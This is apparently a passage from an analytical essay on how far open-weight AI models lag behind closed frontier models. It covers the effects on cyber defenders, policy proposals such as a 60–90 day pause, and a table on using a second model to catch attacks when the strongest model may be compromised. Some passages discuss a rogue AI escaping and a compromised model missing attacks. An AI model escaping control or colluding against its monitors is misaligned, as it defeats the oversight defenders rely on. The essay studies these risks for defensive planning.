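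Some open developers are becoming less open. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, and said the model rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Epoch AI had noticed signs of this shift in April, both at Alibaba and at Meta, which once championed open models. Baidu went the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success.

Others publish their weights but limit what the model can do. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by about 140 points on the 400-point scale. The model still scored about 375 points above Kimi K3, so the removal took away a little over a quarter of the improvement over Kimi K3. Z.ai kept the hacking skills in GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. A two-week delay hurts a defender much less than losing a quarter of the improvement.

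Governments could also widen the gap for some defenders. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Attackers could ignore such a ban, but in early December it would have raised an affected defender's lag in general ability from about three months to six. If the same lags held for hacking, attackers could handle tasks 2.4 times as long as the defender's model could, instead of 1.6 times.

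Lambert considers banning open models unworkable, because another country would train and release them anyway. That is a good objection to a ban meant to keep such models from criminals, but a much weaker one to a rule for government contractors, who have to obey it. The committee chairs also want to build up American open models. If that worked, contractors would give up less capability by following the rule. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models so far.

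The price advantage of open models has shrunk faster than any of these forces would suggest. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that an open model was the strongest choice at 41% of budgets in June and 3% at the end of October. Village sells software and uses its own scores, and the budgets range from 1% to 300% of the cost of GPT-5. If its figures are right, defenders can now usually get a better closed model for the same money, so those who choose an open model do so mainly for independence.

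### If the frontier slowed down

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that when a frontier developer has built a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to make AI development safer, but it would also affect how far non-frontier models lag behind frontier ones.

If the leading developers build a much stronger model every six months and all other work stops during the wait, each cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months. The doubling time for cyber tasks would rise from 4.7 months to between 6.3 and 7.1. If open developers slowed down by the same proportion and stayed six months behind, the frontier model could complete tasks 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as their models could, instead of 2.4 times.

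If open developers kept their present pace, they would gain two to three months per cycle and reach the frontier after two or three cycles. That is probably too optimistic, because they rely heavily on copying methods and outputs from closed models and would have less to copy as they got closer. The slowdown would be smaller than in this example if developers could do other useful work while they waited.

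The proposal limits how a developer uses its new model, and the benefit to defenders depends on whether they can use that model during the wait. If the company released it, or gave it to selected defenders, they would have extra time to find and fix flaws before a stronger model existed. If the company kept it private, a rogue AI that escaped during the wait could be up to three months further ahead of the public frontier than if the company had released the model promptly. A law that paced development without addressing access could therefore narrow the published lag but do little to reduce a defender's effective lag.

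### Two futures

The capability lost by using a different model depends on how far that model lags behind the frontier and how fast the frontier is moving. The loss would grow if the lag stayed at six months while progress became twice as fast, and shrink if progress continued at today's rate while the lag halved.

The table below assumes that attacks get harder as fast as the strongest model improves, so that model keeps catching 90% of them when it is not compromised. At the frontier's current pace, a model six months behind scores seven points lower on Epoch AI's index. The example converts points into success rates using ARC-AGI's steep slope. As before, q is the chance that the strongest model is compromised.

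| Future | Frontier tasks are longer by a factor of | Attacks the second model catches | Replacing the strongest model pays if q exceeds | Extra attacks stopped by adding the second model, at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today: six-month lag | 2.4 | 67% | 25% | 6.7 in 100 |
| Same lag, progress twice as fast | 5.9 | 32% | 64% | 3.2 in 100 |
| Lag halves, progress as today | 1.6 | 81% | 10% | 8.1 in 100 |
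| Lag halves, progress twice as fast | 2.4 | 67% | 25% | 6.7 in 100 |

If progress speeds up and the lag doesn't shrink, replacing the strongest model becomes unreasonable for almost every defender, and even adding a second model helps only half as much. If the lag halves instead, replacement makes sense for a defender who sees a one-in-ten chance that the strongest model is compromised. The last row shows that open developers must halve the lag every time progress doubles in speed to keep the capability gap from growing.

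The first future is closer to what has happened in cybersecurity. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The lag also fell over roughly the same years, so the outcome has been nearer to the last row than to either extreme. Nobody knows whether both trends will continue. The lag will be harder to halve again because three months is about as long as a training run takes.

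These losses apply to jobs that depend strongly on ability. With WeirdML's gentler slope, the second model catches 84% of attacks today and would still catch 75% if progress were twice as fast. For jobs that a weaker model already does almost perfectly, such as reproducing a flaw from a good description, neither future would make much difference. A defender can also protect itself against the first future by moving work into fixed rules and automatic checks, which don't need to keep up with the frontier.

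### The same models arm attackers

A shorter lag gives everyone, including criminals, a better model. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting the strongest closed models no longer keeps powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning the same week in June. By August, researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, according to Axios.

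Lambert has also become less sure of his position. He wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. The disclosures don't show that open models were responsible. Lambert's best guess is that more people are working to find and fix flaws. He reads reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system is working.

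A rogue AI gains less from a shorter lag than a criminal does. The rogue AI may already be stronger than any open model, so a better open model adds little to what it can do but improves the defender's second model. A criminal group with no access to frontier models gets the full benefit of the improvement. A defender who faces both threats may therefore have a better second model but busier responders, who miss alarms about rogue AI as well as crime when they are tired.

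AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. If a hospital needs four months to install the resulting fixes, a six-month lag leaves it two months to spare. If the lag falls to three months, attackers will have these abilities a month before the hospital finishes.
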